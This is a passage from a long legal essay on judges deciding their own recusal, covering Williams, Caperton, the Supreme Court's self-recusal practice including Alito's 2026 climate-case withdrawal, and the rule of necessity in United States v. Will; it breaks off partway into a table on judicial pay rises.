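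He also pointed out that Williams had been before Castille in three earlier rounds of litigation, apparently without asking him to step aside (JD Supra, 2016). If Williams's lawyers saw no problem then, it is harder to call the danger obvious. But Maher, who joined the office representing Williams shortly before the Supreme Court took the case, says that Williams's new lawyers found Castille's note while searching boxes of documents.

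Thomas's history describes the old rule fairly, but it does not show why the rule covered only financial interests. Perhaps these were the easiest to prove. Even Coke objected separately to the censors' share of the fines and to their issuing the summons.

### What experiments show about self-judgment

Kennedy cited no research for his claims about psychology. Eldred (2016), in *The Psychology of Conflicts of Interest in Williams v. Pennsylvania*, found this odd, because a brief Eldred had signed described many relevant studies. The blind-spot explanation needs separate evidence for each of its two claims, that people's positions distort their judgment and that people cannot detect the distortion.

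In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross tested the second claim. They described biases such as taking credit for successes while blaming circumstances for failures, and asked people how much these biases affected them and others. Stanford students thought they were less biased than the average American and than their own classmates. Travellers at an airport also thought they were less biased than their fellow travellers.

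In a follow-up study, students compared themselves with other students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and most rated themselves as better than average. The researchers then told them that people tend to overrate themselves on such qualities. Of the students who had rated themselves as better than average, 63% still said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

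The finding held up well when Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the studies with 969 people, having published their plans beforehand. People again rated themselves as less biased than others, by about one standard deviation, which is a large gap for this kind of research. But these studies measure what people believe about their own biases. Some people who say they are less biased than average are right, and none of the participants had a case to decide.

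Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) describes experiments on the first claim. Pairs of volunteers read the same 27 pages of evidence from a real Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. In each pair, one played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, they privately guessed what a judge had awarded, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. On average, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $14,500 higher than the drivers', and the amounts they considered a fair settlement were about $17,700 higher.

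The researchers then varied when the volunteers learned which side they were on. When they knew before reading the file, their guesses differed by about $18,600, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they found out only afterwards, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle. So most of the distortion seems to have happened while they were reading. Deliberate exaggeration is an unlikely cause, because the other side never saw the guesses and a false one could only lose the volunteer the bonus.

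Warning volunteers about the bias did not remove it, just as disclosure failed to protect the people guessing the value of coins in a jar. Volunteers who read about the bias expected it to affect their opponents but did not correct their own guesses. Making volunteers list the weaknesses in their own case cut the gap from about $21,800 to $4,700. This counts against the strongest version of the blind-spot explanation, which holds that only a different judge will do. It suggests that people can sometimes reduce a bias they cannot see if they are made to follow the right procedure.

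The samples were small, and the volunteers were mostly students with little at stake. Eigen and Listokin (2012) found the same pattern among law students in mock appeals. The students were randomly assigned a side, and most came to think the law favoured it.

Judges are trained to avoid such errors. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested whether they do, by giving short problems to 167 federal magistrate judges at a conference. One problem asked how much to award a badly injured man. Some of the judges first had to rule on a hopeless motion claiming that his case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. These judges awarded $882,000 on average and the others awarded $1,249,000, so the irrelevant $75,000 figure reduced the average award by 29%.

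The judges also guessed how often higher courts overturned their decisions compared with their colleagues'. About 56% put themselves in the quarter with the fewest reversals, and 88% in the better half. In a later study by the same three researchers and Johnson, 35 of 36 judges at another conference put themselves in the better half at avoiding racial prejudice in their decisions. At most half of any group can be in its better half, so many of these judges were mistaken, though we can't tell which ones from their answers.

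Both kinds of error are also common outside the courts. Large replication projects have again found that irrelevant numbers influence people's judgments. Zell and colleagues (2020) combined studies of more than 950,000 people and confirmed that most people rate themselves as better than average. The result on racial prejudice should be treated with more caution because the group was so small.

None of these experiments had participants review their own earlier decisions, as Castille did. Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) comes closer. Business students played executives who had $20 million to divide between two parts of a company, one of which had received money before and done badly. Those who had made the earlier choice themselves gave that part an average of about $13 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9.4 million. Later experiments have not always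 found this effect, and an investor who hopes to recover a loss is not much like a judge. The research gives good support to Kennedy's general remarks about bias, but little direct evidence about former prosecutors who become judges.

### Judges who hear the same case again

Judges constantly return to their own decisions, which courts would seldom allow if they acted consistently on this research. A party who wants a trial ruling reconsidered asks the judge who made it. Federal prisoners who claim that their convictions were unlawful normally have to take the claim first to the judge who sentenced them. When a full appeals court rehears a case that three of its members have decided, those three can usually sit and vote again.

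The U.S. Supreme Court's *Liteky v. United States* (1994) explains why opinions formed on the bench rarely disqualify a judge. The defendants had spilled human blood on walls at Fort Benning, an army base, to protest against American involvement in El Salvador. They wanted a different judge for their trial because the judge had convicted one of them, a Catholic priest called Bourgeois, over a protest in 1983 and, they said, had been impatient and hostile towards him.

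Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, rejected the request. He argued that the word "bias" covers only opinions that are wrongful because they are undeserved, rest on information the judge should not have, or are too extreme. A judge who thinks very badly of a defendant after hearing the evidence has formed that view as part of the job, and it disqualifies the judge only if it shows "deep-seated favoritism or antagonism that would make fair judgment impossible". Scalia called it "normal and proper" for a judge to sit again after an appeal court sends a case back, or to try the same defendant more than once.

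The other four justices agreed that the judge could sit but not with all of Scalia's reasoning. Kennedy, who wrote the majority opinion in *Williams* 22 years later, thought Scalia gave too much weight to where a judge's opinion came from. He would have asked whether a fair-minded person could set that opinion aside. His example was an Oregon judge who had promised before a retrial to see that "the woman gets another verdict".

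Kennedy's view of the psychology is more convincing. A judge who formed a firm view of Bourgeois by listening to evidence in 1983 may find it just as hard to give up as one who formed it by reading a newspaper. Scalia's test is a sensible account of which opinions judges are entitled to hold, but it gives no reason to think that the permitted opinions distort what a judge hears next any less than the others do.

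Agencies have even more freedom. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin board of practising doctors investigated Duane Larkin, who performed abortions in Milwaukee. The board suspected him of practising under a false name, letting an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic and illegally splitting fees. It heard witnesses in a closed hearing, where Larkin's lawyer could watch but not cross-examine them. The same board then planned a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence.

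A lower court stopped the second hearing. In response, the board issued formal findings that Larkin had broken the rules and that there were grounds for prosecuting him. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the board. Justice Byron White, who had defended the mayors' courts in the Monroeville case, wrote that combining investigation and judgment does not violate due process "without more". Deciding there is enough evidence to bring a charge is different from deciding the charge is true, and seeing evidence at the first stage does not prove that someone has a closed mind at the second.

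Kennedy took the phrase "psychologically wedded" from this decision, where White had used it for a risk he did not consider intolerably high, and applied it to one he thought was.

The two decisions are not easy to reconcile. A board that has published findings against a doctor has committed itself more publicly than a district attorney who writes a note on a memo. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* (2018) argues that *Williams* therefore raises a substantial question about federal agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which bring charges and then rule on them. Congress has partly addressed the problem by generally barring staff who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it, but the heads of an agency are exempt.

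A much stricter federal statute, section 47 of title 28 of the US Code, bars a judge from hearing an appeal from "a case or issue tried by him". It applies to trial judges who temporarily join an appeals court or are promoted to one. It requires no evidence of bias, so it covers even judges who tried the case fairly and had no other role in it.

### Whether blind spots explain the pattern

The table sets out who may return to a case in which they have already made a decision.

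| Earlier role | Later role | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor who approved a major decision | Judge in the same case | No |
| Judge who investigated and charged a witness in private | Judge at the witness's trial | No |
| Trial judge | Judge on the appeal from that trial | No |
| Trial judge | Judge at a new trial after the appeal | Usually |
| Sentencing judge | Judge of the prisoner's later challenge | Usually |
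| Agency that brought the charge | Agency that decides it | Usually |

An earlier opinion cannot always create a disqualifying blind spot, or all six answers would be no. The explanation fits better if it is limited to people who took a side before they saw the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein's volunteers disagreed far less when they read the file before learning which side they were on. A trial judge likewise hears the evidence before she favours anyone, whereas a prosecutor reads the file in order to build a case. That difference would justify treating Castille differently from the judge in *Liteky*. But it cannot explain why section 47 excludes a trial judge, who never took a side, or why *Withrow* lets a board judge a charge that it brought.

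It helps to ask who will check the decision next. An appeal is meant to let someone other than the trial judge look for mistakes. If the trial judge sat on it, the losing party would have one fewer independent judge, and the other two might defer to the colleague who had seen the witnesses. A judge who reconsiders her own ruling or holds a new trial does not remove that protection, because the losing party can still appeal. Larkin, too, could have asked the courts to review a suspension. But Castille sat on the state's highest court, so Williams had no right to a further hearing and could only ask the U.S. Supreme Court to take his case.

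On this view, the law usually deals with judges' blind spots by adding a second judge instead of removing the first. White seems to have accepted part of this reasoning in *Withrow*. He said that letting people review their own earlier decisions raised problems that the board's work in Larkin's case did not.

*Murchison* is harder to explain this way, since the two men could appeal and did. But an appeal court works from the written record, which could not show whether White had been insolent, and that was the part of the decision that most needed checking. Decisions of the mayor's court in Monroeville could also be checked later, and the Supreme Court still condemned it. But that judge had money to raise, and the Court seems to have been less willing to tolerate a temptation than an honest mistake.

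Where judges may still review their own decisions, the reason is often the time and effort needed to replace them. A judge who has spent months on a case knows it better than any replacement, and small agencies may have nobody else to decide their cases. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit considered these concerns in *United States v. Robin* (1977), which dealt with when to send a case back to a different judge. It asked whether the original judge would have substantial difficulty putting aside views that the appeals court had found to be wrong, whether a new judge would better preserve the appearance of justice, and whether the change would waste more effort than the gain in apparent fairness was worth.

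## Who decides whether a judge must step aside: Caperton and the US Supreme Court

The mayor of North College Hill overruled Tumey's objection to him. Justice Goldberg overruled the objection to his family's bank shares, and Chief Justice Castille refused to step aside from the case of a man whose death sentence he had sought. In each case, the judge decided whether doubts about his own impartiality were justified. The Australian Law Reform Commission calls this the self-recusal procedure, and many courts use it. It seems to break the nemo iudex rule while applying it. A challenged judge has a reputation to protect, and any bias he cannot see in himself will remain when he rules on the challenge.

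### A $3 million election

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a judge who had refused three times to step aside from a dispute between two coal businesses. According to the opinions in Justia's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), a West Virginia jury found in August 2002 that Massey had defrauded Hugh Caperton and his companies and interfered with their contracts, and awarded them $50 million. The trial judge found that Massey had weighed the costs and benefits and concluded that it would profit from destroying Caperton's businesses.

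Massey would next appeal to the state's highest court, which has five elected justices. One of them, Warren McGraw, was up for re-election in 2004. Don Blankenship, Massey's chairman and chief executive, supported McGraw's opponent, a lawyer named Brent Benjamin. Blankenship gave Benjamin's campaign committee $1,000, the legal maximum. He also gave almost $2.5 million to And For The Sake Of The Kids, a group that campaigned against McGraw, and spent just over $500,000 on letters and advertisements of his own. The total was three times what Benjamin's committee spent, and more than all his other supporters spent together. Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote.

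Caperton asked Benjamin to step aside in October 2005, before Massey had filed its appeal. Benjamin refused six months later, saying he had found "no objective information" that he was biased. In November 2007 the court threw out the $50 million award by three votes to two, with Benjamin in the majority. The majority agreed that Massey's conduct deserved such a judgment, but held that a contract clause required Caperton to sue elsewhere and that an earlier judgment in another state barred the claim. Massey had not been a party to the contract or to the earlier case.

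Photographs then emerged of another justice in the majority, Elliott Maynard, on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera while the case was pending. Maynard withdrew from the rehearing, as did Larry Starcher, a dissenter who had publicly criticised Blankenship. Starcher urged Benjamin to withdraw too, but Benjamin again refused. As acting chief justice, Benjamin also chose the two judges who replaced Maynard and Starcher.

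Caperton asked Benjamin a third time to step aside, citing a poll in which more than 67% of West Virginians doubted that he would be fair. Benjamin refused, dismissing it as a "push poll", a survey designed to produce the answers its sponsor wants. In April 2008 the court ruled for Massey again, by the same margin.

### The "serious risk" standard

The U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that due process had required Benjamin to step aside. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that there is "a serious risk of actual bias" when someone with a personal stake had a "significant and disproportionate influence" on who would judge the case. The influence must come from raising money for the judge's election campaign, or directing it, at a time when the lawsuit was under way or about to begin. To assess that influence, a court should compare the person's spending with the total given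 to the campaign and the total spent on the election, and consider that spending's apparent effect on the result.

Massey argued that Benjamin had won for other reasons, including endorsements from all but one of the state's major newspapers and a speech by McGraw that had hurt his own campaign. Kennedy answered that Caperton did not have to prove that the money had decided the election, just as he did not have to prove that Benjamin was biased. Either would be hard to prove, especially when "the sole trier of fact is the one accused of bias".

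Benjamin had no money at stake, and nobody alleged that he had made a deal with Blankenship. The alleged problem was his gratitude, which Kennedy treated as a temptation under Taft's test from *Tumey*. That fits the motive explanation, but Kennedy relied on blind spots to explain why Benjamin's own assurances could not settle the matter. He did not question that Benjamin had searched his conscience and found nothing improper. His concern was that a judge may misread "the real motives at work", and that nobody else can check. Judges may still examine their own motives under *Caperton*, but finding nothing improper does not end the inquiry.

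Kennedy also extended the old maxim, writing that similar fears arise when "a man chooses the judge in his own cause" without the other side's consent. Blankenship was not the judge, so this version of the rule is about a party's influence over who hears the case.

Like Dimes and Pinochet, Caperton gained little from winning this point. The West Virginia court reheard the case without Benjamin in November 2009 and ruled for Massey again, this time by four votes to one.

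### Forty questions and a predicted flood

Chief Justice Roberts dissented, joined by three other justices. He said the Court had previously required disqualification under the due process clause in only two situations, when the judge had a financial interest and in certain trials for contempt of court. He thought both were reasonably easy to recognise, whereas a "probability of bias" had no clear limits. He listed 40 questions that lower courts would now have to answer. For example:

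- How much money is too much, and does the risk of bias fade as the election recedes?
- If a trade union or an industry association spends the money, must the judge withdraw from every case that affects its members?
- Does a judge owe a "debt of hostility" to people who spent heavily to defeat him?
- Does a newspaper's endorsement create the same debt of gratitude as money?
- If other judges review the refusal to step aside, does that dispose of the constitutional complaint?

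Roberts also pointed out that Benjamin's campaign controlled only $1,000 of Blankenship's money, and that independent advertisements sometimes hurt the candidate they are meant to help. This is a weaker argument, because people can be grateful for help they did not control.

His complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Kennedy repeatedly called the facts extreme, which helps a court when someone has spent as much as Blankenship, but not when someone has spent a third as much. Still, the older cases on money also depended on questions of degree. The mayor of Xenia could sit as a judge and the mayor of Monroeville could not, mainly because Xenia's mayor had less responsibility for the town's finances. Kennedy observed that the Monroeville decision had not produced a flood of motions.

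Roberts expected the Caperton decision to bring a wave of motions asking judges to step aside. He noted that people often file claims with little chance of success. Only about 1.1% of petitions to the U.S. Supreme Court succeeded, yet litigants had filed 8,241 in the previous term. Because every motion would accuse a judge of bias, he thought the decision would harm public confidence more than an occasional failure to step aside would. He also recalled a 1989 decision that had allowed some civil penalties to count as a second punishment for the same offence. The Court had said that its rule was for rare cases, but abandoned it eight years later after a wave of new claims.

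In a separate dissent, which Justia summarises, Justice Scalia warned that the new standard would turn litigation into even more of a game for lawyers in the 39 states that elect judges. Esenberg, in *If You Speak Up, Must You Stand Down*, also thought the majority had underestimated the potential for mischief, and expected litigants to "play the Caperton card", particularly in prominent cases before appeal courts with several members.

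The comparison with the 1989 decision has not held up, since *Caperton* has lasted 17 years and the Court built on it in *Williams*. Published rulings that remove a judge because of campaign money have remained rare, as Kennedy expected. But Roberts was worried about how many motions people would file, whether or not they succeeded, and these are hard to count because judges deny many of them without a published opinion. The evidence is therefore stronger against his prediction that the Court would regret the standard than against his prediction that more people would try to use it.

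### Nine justices who decide alone

Unlike West Virginia's justices, the members of the U.S. Supreme Court have no higher court above them. Johnson (2026) writes in *Supreme Court recusals stop music case in its tracks, strike warning note* that they "largely police themselves". Section 455, the federal recusal statute, applies to them as it does to other federal judges. But each justice decides whether the statute requires them to step aside, and the other justices do not review that decision.

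Justices seldom explain these decisions. The best-known exception is Scalia's March 2004 memorandum. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, was suing for records of an energy policy group led by Vice President Dick Cheney. Three weeks after the Court agreed to hear the case, Scalia went duck hunting in Louisiana with Cheney, whom he had known for years, and flew there on Cheney's official plane. The Sierra Club asked him to withdraw.

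Scalia refused to step aside and described the trip in detail. He said that he and Cheney had never been alone in a hunting blind, and that the free flight had saved him no money because he had bought a round-trip ticket to get home. If people could reasonably think a justice would sell his vote for so little, he wrote, "the Nation is in deeper trouble than I had imagined". He argued that friendship had traditionally disqualified a justice only when the friend's own money or freedom was at stake, whereas the Sierra Club was suing Cheney over official business. He also noted that nobody could replace him, so his absence might produce a four–four tie.

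This last remark addresses only the motive explanation. A free flight probably would not bribe a Supreme Court justice. But a man who has spent a few days hunting with a friend may honestly find that friend's legal position more reasonable than he otherwise would, and Scalia could not rule that out by examining himself. His historical argument about friendship was stronger, because a justice appointed by a president will often know senior members of the government.

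In November 2023, after months of reports about justices' undisclosed gifts and travel, the Court adopted its first written code of conduct. Under the code, justices should step aside when an unbiased and reasonable person who knew all the relevant circumstances would doubt that they could be fair. The code also presumes that they are impartial and obliges them to sit unless disqualified. Above the Law's *Supreme Court Adopts New Process To Avoid Conflicts Of Interest* (2026) calls it a "14-page pinky swear". The code does not give anyone the job of receiving complaints or the power to overrule a justice.

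The jibe is a little unfair, because a published code gives critics a specific standard to hold a justice to. In December 2024 Justice Neil Gorsuch withdrew from an environmental case six days before the hearing, after taking part in it since March. Bloomberg Government's *Gorsuch Recuses from Environmental Case With Argument Looming* (2024) reported that members of Congress had urged him to withdraw because of his ties to a Colorado businessman, Philip Anschutz. Gorsuch said his decision was consistent with the code, but did not say which part of it applied.

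### Oil shares and the Boulder climate case

A dispute in 2026 tested the arrangement more severely. Local officials in Boulder, Colorado, were suing the oil companies Suncor and ExxonMobil for allegedly deceiving the public about climate change. According to ABC News' *Alito steps aside in a major climate case after scrutiny* (2026), dozens of similar lawsuits were under way, with billions of dollars potentially at stake. The companies argued that state courts were the wrong place to address a global problem.

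Justice Samuel Alito owned no shares in Suncor or ExxonMobil, but he had holdings in other oil companies, including ConocoPhillips and Phillips 66. In 2023 he took no part when the Court refused to hear a petition from Suncor and ExxonMobil. Revolving Door Project's *Sam Alito’s Latest Reversal at the Supreme Court Is an Absolute Embarrassment* notes that he gave no reason then, and that he took part in 2026 when the Court accepted their second petition in the same case.

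The companies had evidently thought about the justices' investments. The New Republic's *Samuel Alito Has a Corruption Problem* quotes an earlier filing in which their lawyers recommended the case to the Court partly because it had only two defendants and so was "less likely" to "present recusal issues". Pointing this out was legitimate, but it shows that litigants can plan around a rule that depends on the names of the parties.

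In May, after environmental and watchdog groups complained to leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, a spokesperson for the Court said that Alito had no financial interest in any party. The Court's legal counsel had advised him that "his recusal is not required", according to E&E News' *Alito’s ‘recusal is not required’ in climate case, Supreme Court spokesperson says*. On 28 September, a week before the hearing, a letter announced, without giving a reason, that he would no longer participate.

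Alito explained his decision two days later in an interview with Bloomberg, quoted in Reason's *Justice Alito Says Recusal in Suncor Energy v. Boulder County* (2026). He said he had looked more closely at the arguments on both sides and concluded that withdrawing was "the prudent step", though he still thought the law did not require it. He called it a "difficult judgment call". He also said his wife had inherited the energy shares and wanted to keep them.

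Alito was right that the flat ban on shareholdings covers only shares in a party. But the same paragraph of section 455 also disqualifies a judge if the judge or their spouse has "any other interest that could be substantially affected by the outcome". Whether a ruling on climate lawsuits could substantially affect the value of ConocoPhillips shares is a question of degree, similar to the one Australian judges ask about shares in listed companies. Alito was therefore estimating how the case would affect his own household's investments, with advice that the public could not read.

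He also withdrew after the Court had agreed to hear the case. *Alito’s Recusal From Climate Case* (Lavelle, 2026) raises the possibility that his earlier participation was pivotal. It takes four votes to accept a case, and the Court does not normally publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have accepted this one without him. In *Williams*, the Court refused to ask whether Castille's vote had made a difference and set the whole decision aside. In the Boulder case, it went ahead with the hearing on 5 October, the first of its new term (Balls and Strikes, *Oil Companies Are Begging the Supreme Court*, 2026). One defence is that agreeing to hear a case does not decide who wins it, but if the Court had refused the petition, as it did in 2023, the officials in Boulder could have carried on with their lawsuit.

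Some commentators thought Alito should have stayed. A Wall Street Journal editorial derided the campaign for his withdrawal, and Brown (2026) replied in a letter to the newspaper, *A Recusal Question Justice Alito Can’t Avoid*. Critics from the other side had called on Justice Elena Kagan to withdraw from the same case. Rogers (2026), in *Kagan’s climate conflict is obvious*, objected that under federal law judges "shall" step aside when their impartiality is in question, yet Kagan was deciding for herself whether this applied to her. Alito's critics and Kagan's critics were making the same complaint about the procedure.

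### Software that compares names

The Court had changed its screening for conflicts earlier that year. Howe explains in *Supreme Court updates recusals process* that new software compares the parties and lawyers in each case with lists that each justice's staff draw up. Since 16 March 2026, litigants have had to supply full lists of the parties, with the stock-market symbols of any listed companies. The justices' staff still make their own checks.

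Lower federal courts have used similar software since 2007, according to ABC 17 News. Fix the Court, a group that campaigns for Supreme Court reform, complained in *Better Late Than Never* (2026) that the justices took 827 days to introduce the software after adopting their code. The group expected only a modest improvement, because only Roberts and Alito still owned individual shares, Roberts in two companies and Alito in more than two dozen.

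Such software is useful against forgetfulness, the excuse many judges gave in the Wall Street Journal's investigation. It might also prevent some late withdrawals. In January 2026 Alito left a case about damage to the Louisiana coast less than a week before the hearing, because a company in which he owned shares was still a party in the lower court, though not in the Supreme Court. But comparing names could not have settled the dispute about Boulder, since everyone knew that ConocoPhillips was not a party. The remaining question was how much the result might matter to its shareholders, and the justice would still have to decide that.

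### The case for letting judges decide

The first advantage of letting judges decide whether to step aside is that they know the facts. Only Scalia and his companions knew what happened on the hunting trip, and Lord Hoffmann knew about his directorship long before Pinochet's lawyers did. Another judge would have to ask for this information, and courts dislike questioning judges about their private lives.

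It is also quick. A trial judge can rule on an objection in minutes and carry on, whereas sending the question to someone else might hold up witnesses and a jury for days. The delay would itself encourage tactical challenges. A defendant who wants to put off a trial, or who has drawn a judge known for harsh sentences, has a reason to object whether or not the judge is biased.

The tactical use of recusal is a greater danger at the U.S. Supreme Court because nobody can take the place of a justice who withdraws. Inside Climate News' *Alito's Recusal in Oil Case Renews Questions About Justice's Investments* points out that the remaining eight may then split evenly, which leaves the lower court's ruling standing. If enough justices withdraw, the Court cannot act at all. Hicks (2026), in *Supreme Court Can't Take up Copyright Case*, describes a copyright petition to which this happened in October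 2026.

Orth (2023), in *The Right to an Impartial Judge and "Involuntary Recusal"*, reports a further reason that Roberts gave in 2011. If the justices reviewed each other's recusal decisions, they could change the result of a case by choosing which of them heard it. Four justices who expected to lose by one vote might be tempted to disqualify one of the other five and so produce a tie. This is a serious worry, but it applies to the present system too, because a justice who decides alone whether to sit can also affect the outcome, and has a more personal interest in that decision than the other eight do.

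The argument from knowledge is a good reason to make the challenged judge state the facts, but somebody else could then decide whether those facts require the judge to step aside. Speed matters a great deal in the middle of a trial, but much less in an appeal like the Boulder case, where the Court held the hearing more than seven months after agreeing to hear the case.

A subtler defence is that the modern test requires judges to decide what a reasonable outsider would think, rather than to examine their own minds, and a judge who is biased about the case might still get that right. In practice, judges tend to go back to the easier question of whether they are actually biased. Benjamin looked for proof that he was, although Caperton's third motion complained that this was the wrong standard under West Virginia law. Magill, the Westminster auditor, had likewise written "I am not biased". The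 experiments on the bias blind spot suggest that nearly everyone who asks themselves whether they are biased will conclude that they are not.

### Another judge, the full bench or written reasons

In California's trial courts, a judge who refuses to step aside may not rule on the challenge, so another judge decides it. The second judge has no reputation at stake and does not share the first judge's ties to the parties. But the two may be colleagues, and Lord Goff thought judges were reluctant to investigate one another even when a higher court was reviewing the case.

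In its final report, completed in 2021, the Australian Law Reform Commission recommended that federal courts reconsider the self-recusal procedure. It wanted a judge sitting alone to be able to pass an objection to a colleague in suitable cases, and judges sitting together to be able to decide it as a group. In 2022 the government supported in principle a separate proposal for a federal judicial commission to deal with complaints about judges, but it left the courts to consider their own procedures. Under existing Australian law, a federal judge who hears a matter in which they have a personal interest may also be committing a crime, as the Law Reform Commission's earlier paper noted, but the offence is of little use to a litigant who only wants a different judge.

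The High Court of Australia considered this question in *QYFM* in 2023. The name is a pseudonym for a man who had lost his visa after a conviction for a drug offence. He appealed to a bench of three federal judges. One of them, Justice Robert Bromwich, had been the director of public prosecutions and had personally appeared to oppose the man's appeal against that conviction. Bromwich told the parties about this and heard their objection. The other two judges left the decision to him, and he rejected the objection.

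A majority of Australia's High Court held that Bromwich should not have sat. Roberts would presumably have objected, as he did in *Williams*, that the judge was not returning to a question he had already considered, since the visa appeal did not reopen the conviction. The majority thought an observer might still doubt whether a former prosecutor could be neutral towards a man he had helped keep convicted.

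Several of the judges also criticised the procedure. An objection to one member of a bench concerns whether the whole bench can lawfully decide the case, so if that member does not withdraw, the whole bench has to rule on the objection. This reasoning resembles Kennedy's reply in *Williams* to the argument that one vote had made no difference. All three judges join a decision that may be invalid because of one of them, so all three have a reason to care about the objection.

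Orth recounts that civil rights campaigners challenged amendments to North Carolina's constitution and asked two justices of the state's highest court to step aside. One had been a member of the legislature that proposed the amendments, and the other's father was a defendant. The court allowed each justice to decide alone or to refer the question to their colleagues, who could disqualify them by majority vote. Both justices chose to decide for themselves and stayed on the case.

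The option to ask for a second opinion does little for the litigants who need it most, because a justice who has no doubts about hearing a case is unlikely to use it. A justice who has doubts can already withdraw.

Orth nevertheless defends letting justices decide for themselves whether to step aside. He argues that the state constitution fixes the number of justices and does not let the court reduce it for a particular case. He adds that an outside commission would have the same power to influence results by choosing who sits, and that people would soon question its members' impartiality too, which could lead to an endless series of commissions. The constitutional argument is specific to North Carolina. The argument about an endless series is weaker, because appeals also have to stop somewhere and nobody concludes that there should be none. A single independent review can catch mistakes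 even if its own decision is not reviewed.

Stand-ins would solve the problem of empty seats but create other difficulties. In November 2016 the same court adopted a rule allowing its chief justice to recall a retired justice to avoid a tie. Critics objected, and the court repealed the rule a month later, having never used it. Benjamin's choice of two replacements in Caperton's case shows why people might worry about who picks stand-ins.

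Requiring written reasons is the easiest reform, and it is compatible with any of the others. Written reasons put the facts on record and let outsiders compare decisions. They would have been useful in the Boulder case, where the public had no official explanation of why Alito withdrew in 2023, took part in February 2026 and withdrew again in September. They can also reveal a mistake, as Benjamin's opinions did by showing that he had asked for proof of actual bias. But writing reasons does not make judges aware of a bias they cannot see in themselves, so the reasons help most where somebody else can read them and overrule the judge.

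### Whether stepping aside restores trust

In *Caperton*, Kennedy and Roberts both appealed to public confidence in the courts but drew opposite conclusions about how to protect it. The only survey evidence before them was Caperton's own poll, which could not show whether people would have trusted the court more if Benjamin had stepped aside.

In a survey experiment published in 2012, the political scientists James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira gave people different versions of a short story about a judge and a litigant who had supported the judge's election campaign, and asked how fair and legitimate the court seemed. Campaign support lowered people's opinion of the court. When the judge stepped aside, their opinion improved, but it remained well below that of people whose story contained no conflict of interest.

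People were also suspicious when the judge had turned the money down. The motive explanation does not easily account for this public suspicion, because a judge who refuses a contribution has not profited from it and has arguably shown integrity. Some respondents may have been reacting to a litigant's attempt to buy influence, which a judge cannot undo by stepping aside. If so, limits on campaign spending might protect confidence in elected courts better than stricter recusal rules.

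The experiment is a reasonable guide to first impressions of an invented judge, but it is less informative about real courts, where most people never hear that a judge has withdrawn. It also compared judges who stayed with judges who left, without varying who decided whether they should step aside. A litigant whose objection fails might accept the result more readily from three other judges than from the one she objected to, but it would take a separate experiment to test this.

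## When every judge has a stake: United States v. Will

A litigant who objects to a judge normally expects another judge to take over. In the late 1970s, a group of American judges sued over their own pay. The result would affect every federal judge in the country, so no disinterested judge could hear the case.

The US Constitution forbids Congress from reducing federal judges' pay while they hold office. Alexander Hamilton defended this protection by arguing that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". James Madison wanted to ban increases as well, because judges might defer to a Congress that was considering raising their pay. He suggested tying their pay to the price of wheat to allow for inflation. The other delegates to the constitutional convention chose to let Congress raise judges' pay.

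In 1975 Congress gave judges and senior officials the same yearly cost-of-living rise as other federal employees, taking effect each 1 October. It then cancelled or reduced the rise for four years in a row, for its own members as well as for judges. In February 1978, 13 trial judges sued in a federal court in Illinois on behalf of all the judges who had lost money in the first two years. A second lawsuit covered the other two years.

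The first suit went to a newly appointed judge, who had taken office too late to claim either of the pay rises in dispute. But the ruling would also affect future rises, and by the time of the second suit the judge had a claim too. The judge ruled against the government on all four years, and the government appealed.

In *United States v. Will* (1980), named after one of the judges who sued, the U.S. Supreme Court justices first had to decide whether they could hear the appeal. Their financial interest seemed to disqualify all of them under section 455, the federal recusal statute. The government agreed that they could sit, but the justices examined the question as carefully as if it had objected.

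### The rule of necessity

The Court relied on the rule of necessity, under which a judge with a stake in a case may hear it when every available judge has the same stake. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion, printed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports Volume 449* (1982), traces the rule to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford was allowed to judge a case in which he was a party because the law provided no way to appoint anyone else. A law book of 1668 applied the rule to suits against all the judges of a court: "by necessity they shall be their own Judges". In 1822 James Kent, the head of New York's Court of Chancery, heard a case in which his brother-in-law was a party because the state had no substitute for him.

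The rule of necessity both permits and requires an interested judge to hear a case that nobody else can hear. Burger quoted a standard legal textbook, which said that such a judge "not only may but must" take part. In 1920 the Supreme Court decided another judge's claim about his own pay. The justices said they regretted having to decide it, but the judge had no other court of appeal.

Section 455 doesn't mention the rule of necessity, and Burger did not believe Congress had meant to abolish it. The congressional reports on the statute repeatedly assumed that another judge would replace one who stepped aside. An earlier disqualification law, passed in 1911, had existed alongside the rule without question. Congress also wanted to give litigants a fair court, and a ban that removed every judge would have left them with no court. A separate law allows the chief justice to send some appeals to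 a lower court when too few justices can sit, but the judges there had the same interest in the pay rises.

Vermeule doubts that the rule of necessity is needed. If nobody impartial can hear a case, perhaps nobody should hear it. Federal judges already decline cases for many practical reasons, despite their supposed duty to decide whatever comes before them. He also asks why judges should have a court that is bound to be biased in their favour when they could rely on the political process to protect them. The best justification he can find is that protecting judges' pay makes it harder for politicians to punish them for their rulings, which benefits everyone.

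Vermeule's alternative has a serious weakness in this case, because the political process meant Congress, which had made the cuts. If no court could hear the judges' claim, the cuts would stand, and Congress alone would decide whether it had the power to make them. The choice was therefore between judges and legislators who both had a stake in the outcome. Vermeule observes that in the hardest cases the maxim counts against both options, and this seems to be one of them.

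### How the justices ruled on their own pay

Justice Harry Blackmun took no part in the decision, and the other eight justices were unanimous. They held that Congress may cancel a planned pay rise for judges before it takes effect, but not afterwards, because by then the rise is part of their protected pay.

| Rise due on 1 October | Size of the rise | When the president signed the law stopping or reducing it | Was the law valid? |
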